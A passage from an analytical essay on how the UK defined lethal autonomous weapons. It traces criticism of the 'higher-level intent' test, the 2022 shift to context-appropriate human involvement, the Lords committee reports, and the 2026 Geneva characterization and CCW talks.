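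Some critics allege a motive more directly than others. Lundgren and Wood write that the definition "appears to be designed to satisfy a political aim", which is to let the UK proclaim that it rejects autonomous weapons. They infer this from the text of the 2017 publication, and the inference is more plausible about the decision to build policy on the definition than about its original drafting. Article 36 came close to the same charge in September 2017, writing that the British approach "seeks to situate the problem so far in the future" that computers could repeatedly make targeting choices without restriction. It had been milder in April 2016, when it wrote in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that the "narrow and futuristic concept" appeared permissive and that the UK was failing to address current developments.

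The Lords committee was more worried about carelessness than about a deliberate plan. It feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", as quoted by Article 36, and warned that the UK could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", according to the trade publication Army Technology. The committee's findings on weapons rest on less work than the size of its inquiry suggests. It took evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months, but the inquiry covered AI in general, and weapons took up paragraphs 334 to 346 of the report. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Lord Browne noted that the committee had admitted it lacked the time or capacity to deal with the subject, and he called for a separate inquiry.

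The definition suited the government, but that does not prove much either. A United Nations research institute, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, observed that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons would look for definitions that served their interests. A government that opposes new law benefits from a narrow definition, as campaigners for a ban do from a broad one.

A pledge that covers only machines that understand intent leaves out the image-classifier drone, whether or not anybody planned the omission. But ministers had also promised that weapons would always be under human control, so it goes too far to say that British policy restricted nothing. In 2013, Article 36 itself wrote that such commitments implicitly and permanently ruled out fully autonomous weapons, although it thought the 2011 note cast doubt on those commitments.

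### Is the threshold still out of reach?

A promise not to build a system that is impossible today will matter if that system becomes possible. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that rules about future systems can forbid uses in advance and so let regulation get ahead of technology. They still reject the approach in general because they find it paternalistic and think it may hold back innovation. For weapons, they add that it distracts from the problems of existing systems, and that a ban on hypothetical features such as "understanding" leaves out the weapons states are developing.

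The objection about innovation is weak because the purpose of arms control is to hold back some kinds of weapon. The worry about distraction is more serious. A state could regulate present and future weapons together, but the British pledge could cover only the one category in the definition, which included no present weapons.

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Taddeo and Blanchard wrote that AI was "very unlikely" to gain the required understanding. That view has held up poorly, because by late 2026 people routinely give AI agents a broad goal and leave them to choose an approach, work out the steps and carry them out. In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood treated their propaganda chatbot as an ordinary example.

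Whether such systems "understand" higher-level intent depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. If it requires the self-awareness that the Ministry originally expected, systems may still be far from meeting it. Lundgren and Wood likewise regard machines that could bear responsibility for their choices as far-future science fiction.

If the definition is read in terms of behaviour, a current AI agent could meet part of it. If a commander ordered the agent to keep a road open overnight, it could turn the order into a plan and revise the plan as reports came in. Engineers would have to connect it to sensors and weapons to meet the rest of the definition. It might perform badly in combat, but the definition requires only that a system can take "appropriate action" and sets no standard of reliability.

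So if the UK had not dropped the definition in 2022, its pledge might by now have begun to restrict some weapons. It would have covered a drone that could work out what the commander wanted and call off an attack that no longer served that purpose, but still not the drone that attacks anything scoring above 0.9.

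## Did the definition itself hold back regulation?

The UK dropped the higher-level-intent test in 2022. If the definition was keeping the UK from supporting new law, as critics charged, British policy on a treaty should have shifted afterwards. The earlier record is also relevant to the charge, because ministers had taken a position on a treaty before the Ministry of Defence turned its aircraft terminology into weapons policy.

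### Opposition to a ban in 2013

In March 2013 the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt answered a question about weapons that engage targets without further human intervention, which is roughly the functional definition of autonomous weapons. He said existing law was sufficient and a ban unnecessary. So the UK opposed a treaty even under the broad definition, four years before its doctrine linked the narrow definition to weapons policy.

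Burt may not have been thinking of Phalanx. Three months later he said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, which suggests he had future weapons in mind, whatever the question's wording. But his argument doesn't depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. If the law of armed conflict is enough to govern a robot soldier, it is presumably enough to govern an anti-tank missile.

A government's definition is evidently a poor guide to whether it will accept a treaty. The United States has had a functional definition since 2012 and has resisted a treaty anyway. When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in November 2026, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Washington was expected to oppose even starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told him that 130 countries supported such rules and only about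 a dozen opposed them, among them the United States, Israel and Russia. China had supported a ban while using a very narrow definition, though a ban on its terms would have restricted it little.

The CCW's consensus rule weakens the charge further. Even if the UK had adopted the American definition in 2013 and supported a treaty, the United States or Russia alone could have blocked it, so the legal result would probably have been the same. British support might still have mattered, since it would have left the remaining opponents more isolated. States can also make a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and the UK joined both treaties.

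### What replaced the test

The Ministry of Defence published its new policy, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", in June 2022. In an annex on LAWS, the ministry dropped the requirement that a system understand higher-level intent, and called any system unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign gave this a mixed welcome in a statement that Article 36 published. They were glad that the government had dropped a "sci-fi-esque framing" that had drawn attention away from weapons close to production. They also approved of it accepting that ethics, as well as law, should help decide where to draw the line. But they complained that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything", and that the military was in effect telling the public to leave the decision to it. The policy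 did not suggest that using autonomous systems against people was a particular concern.

The change affected which weapons the policy covered. The old pledge did not cover the drone from the previous section, which attacks anything its image classifier scores above 0.9 for "tank". Under the 2022 policy, an official has to ask whether people are sufficiently involved in the drone's attacks, regardless of how much it understands.

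*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) explained the new standard more fully in February 2024. It said that the right type and timing of human involvement depends on factors such as the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks in the system's behaviour. A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. This standard is sensible, and it deals with Phalanx much better than the old definition did, because it permits the gun's automatic mode based on where and how the crew uses it.

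It gives much less guidance on the drone. The government defines "human involvement" as every point in a system's life at which qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit it. That includes testing and training before use, setting parameters during use, and investigations and software updates afterwards. An engineer who chose the 0.9 threshold and the officer who drew the patrol area would both count as involved. The government does not say how much involvement is enough, or whether anybody must look at a particular target before the drone fires. In 2013, Article 36 had asked for human control over each individual attack. The government now says that it maintains "meaningful human control", Article 36's phrase, but that people exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement over the system's whole life.

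The Ministry's air power doctrine of 2022, which replaced the 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, also repeats the old pledge that the UK has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood read the doctrine as softening the British definition, but not making it as broad as the functional one. If they are right, the pledge now rules out somewhat more than it did in 2017, though it would be hard to say exactly what.

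### Refusing any definition

In 2018, a House of Lords committee had complained that the UK's definition was wrong. A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023 that the UK's lack of an "operational definition" made it harder for the country to form meaningful policy on autonomous weapons and to take a full part in international talks (paragraph 53). It saw "no good reason" why the UK could not adopt a flexible definition that did not depend on a particular technology, as others had done.

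The committee proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon system, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A "partially" autonomous one would have varying degrees of autonomy in such functions.

The UK government refused both, and this time gave its reasons. It said there is "a strong tendency" in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. It called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's action in Ukraine. It also argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves.

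This unusually frank passage gives both sides of the dispute some support. It supports the critics because the government clearly believed that definitions affect regulation and chose its position on definitions accordingly. But it also suggests that the opposition to a ban came first. On this evidence, the government declined to have a definition in 2024 because it was resisting a treaty, and its earlier, strange definition was not the reason for that resistance.

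The fear itself looks exaggerated. The United States had by then had an official functional definition for more than eleven years, and no ban had followed. (Washington is better placed than London to ignore pressure, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The government's better objection to the committee's wording was that the proposed definitions depend on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. For example, a drone's software might be able to attack without approval, but its operators might have locked that mode so that a person must authorise every strike. Because the drone can select and engage targets by itself, it may count as fully autonomous although it never behaves that way. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might then prohibit a weapon that a person controls. The government called this "an unacceptable constraint". However, this is a reason to write the ban carefully,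 for instance by prohibiting the unlocked mode, and the committee had not asked for a ban.

The government also repeated that existing law already prohibits the outcomes that worried the committee. Burt had said much the same in 2013 about weapons described by their function, and a Ministry official said it in 2017 in defence of the intent test. By 2024 the government was making the argument without any definition, so the argument probably doesn't depend on how the weapons are defined.

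The war in Ukraine complicates any comparison of British policy before and after 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February of that year, four months before the new policy appeared, and the government cited the war when it refused a definition. Dropping the intent test may have made the UK a little more open to regulation while the war pushed it the other way. The record since 2022 isn't enough to separate the two effects, which is why Burt's answer from 2013 is so useful.

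### Is no definition as convenient as a demanding one?

Having no definition is in some ways more convenient for the government, because critics have no text to compare with a weapon. The old definition at least committed the UK to something. If a company had offered the Ministry a drone that could work out what a commander wanted, critics could have cited the doctrine to object. They could also show, as they did for years, that the definition differed from everybody else's.

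A pledge about "autonomous" aircraft also becomes harder to check, because officials can decide case by case that it doesn't cover a new aircraft and nobody can prove them wrong.

On the other hand, the old definition let officials end the discussion early by calling a weapon automated. Now they have to defend the weapon by describing the human involvement, and members of Parliament can ask where it will operate, for how long and against what targets. The government can give vague answers, but it can't say that the question concerns machines nobody has built. Without a definition, the government is about as free to acquire weapons as before, but it has less excuse for not discussing them.

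The use of NATO's definition of "autonomous" came up in April 2024, when the Lords debated the government's reply. The definition describes a system that decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters, using acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. The system does not have to understand anybody's intent. The image-classifier drone would arguably qualify, since it acts within parameters and its designers can't fully predict what it will attack. But NATO defines the word for systems of every kind, including unarmed ones, and does not mention selecting or engaging targets. The definition gives officers a common vocabulary but does not mark out a class of weapons that a pledge or treaty could cover, so it does not supply what the committee had asked for.

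### The wording agreed in Geneva

The UK told Parliament that it would not adopt a functional definition, but two and a half years later it joined a consensus on one in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report on three years of work, and paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition, which covers weapons and technical components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results while no human operator intervenes.

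This is close to the "fully autonomous" definition that the government had refused, and it is based on capability, which the government had objected to. Before the group adopted the text, its Dutch chair explained the wording for the record, and the United Nations published the transcript. The chair said that the group had considered and rejected tests based on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The definition does not depend on whether the machine understands an order.

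The text excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair explained that a particular formation picked out by those people would count as such a group, but a category of targets would not if the system itself chooses among them. A Brimstone missile that a crew fires at one column of tanks would therefore fall outside the wording, but one sent to look for any tanks in an area would fall inside it, as does the tank-hunting drone.

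British diplomats helped make the wording broad. The chair of the negotiations had suggested a version without "can", and the UK asked to restore it. Delegates from Germany, Norway and Canada supported this on 1 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway thought the text needed "can" so that it would not exclude weapons that happened not to kill anyone. The final phrase, "is capable of", has the same effect.

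The UK also proposed that the exclusion should depend on the "circumstances of engagement" as well as on the target. Suppose a commander chooses a convoy but leaves the drone to decide whether to strike it on an open road or in a village. Under the British proposal, the commander's choice of convoy would not be enough to exclude the drone from the category. Israel wanted no such condition, because it considered that a person had already made the critical judgement by choosing the target.

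These proposals are the best evidence that dropping the definition made a difference. A British delegation probably would not have made them while its own doctrine reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand intent, and in earlier years British diplomats had wanted the talks to exclude existing highly automated weapons. The Lords committee of 2018 was therefore probably right that the old definition made it harder to reach an agreed one, though how much harder is less clear. In a November 2025 working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) credited the recent progress mainly to the chair's draft, which delegations had revised line by line since 2024.

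The chair called the agreed wording a "working characterization", and the group asked the Review Conference to endorse its conclusions "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The wording is not a treaty text and does not oblige the UK to change its own vocabulary, which may explain how a government that feared any national definition could accept this one. Sari also thinks the wording leaves important questions open. For example, in a network where the sensors feeding each weapon change from hour to hour, almost any sensor that could contribute to an attack might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a weapon review.

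The government has, however, lost the excuse it gave in 2018, that the experts in Geneva had not agreed on a definition.

### Agreement on the term, but not on a treaty

If definitions had been the main obstacle, the September agreement should have opened the way to negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than seventy states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. The British statements were more reserved. The UK's November 2025 paper praised the draft as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations" but did not mention negotiating a treaty.

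The UK spoke again a week after the group adopted its report, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The British delegate "warmly" welcomed the report and looked forward to a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus. Austria, speaking next, said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing and asked for one to negotiate. The UK's tone was milder than in February 2024, before a different party took power that July, but it neither asked for a treaty nor spoke against one.

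Russia was more direct at the same meeting, saying it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions because existing law already applied in full. Russia had never used the British definition, yet its answer was essentially the one Burt gave in 2013.

The Review Conference met from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 won clear majority support but then failed. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the week. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The majority gave up the word "protocol" on Friday night. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including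 prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

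In Løvold's account, delegates argued about which verb to use, the instrument's legal force and whether it would prohibit anything, but not about what an autonomous weapon is. States had agreed on a definition, at least provisionally, eleven weeks earlier, and this did not lead to a treaty. Løvold also reports no British objection, so the outcome would probably have been the same whatever definition the UK had used.

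The choice of forum has held back a treaty more than the definition did, because either of the two main opponents can keep blocking one in the CCW. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The UK has reasons to prefer the CCW, whose members have very different military interests and include the states a treaty would most need to bind. The UK described the CCW as "the best forum" for any further discussion in November 2025, and as "uniquely suited" to the work in September 2026.
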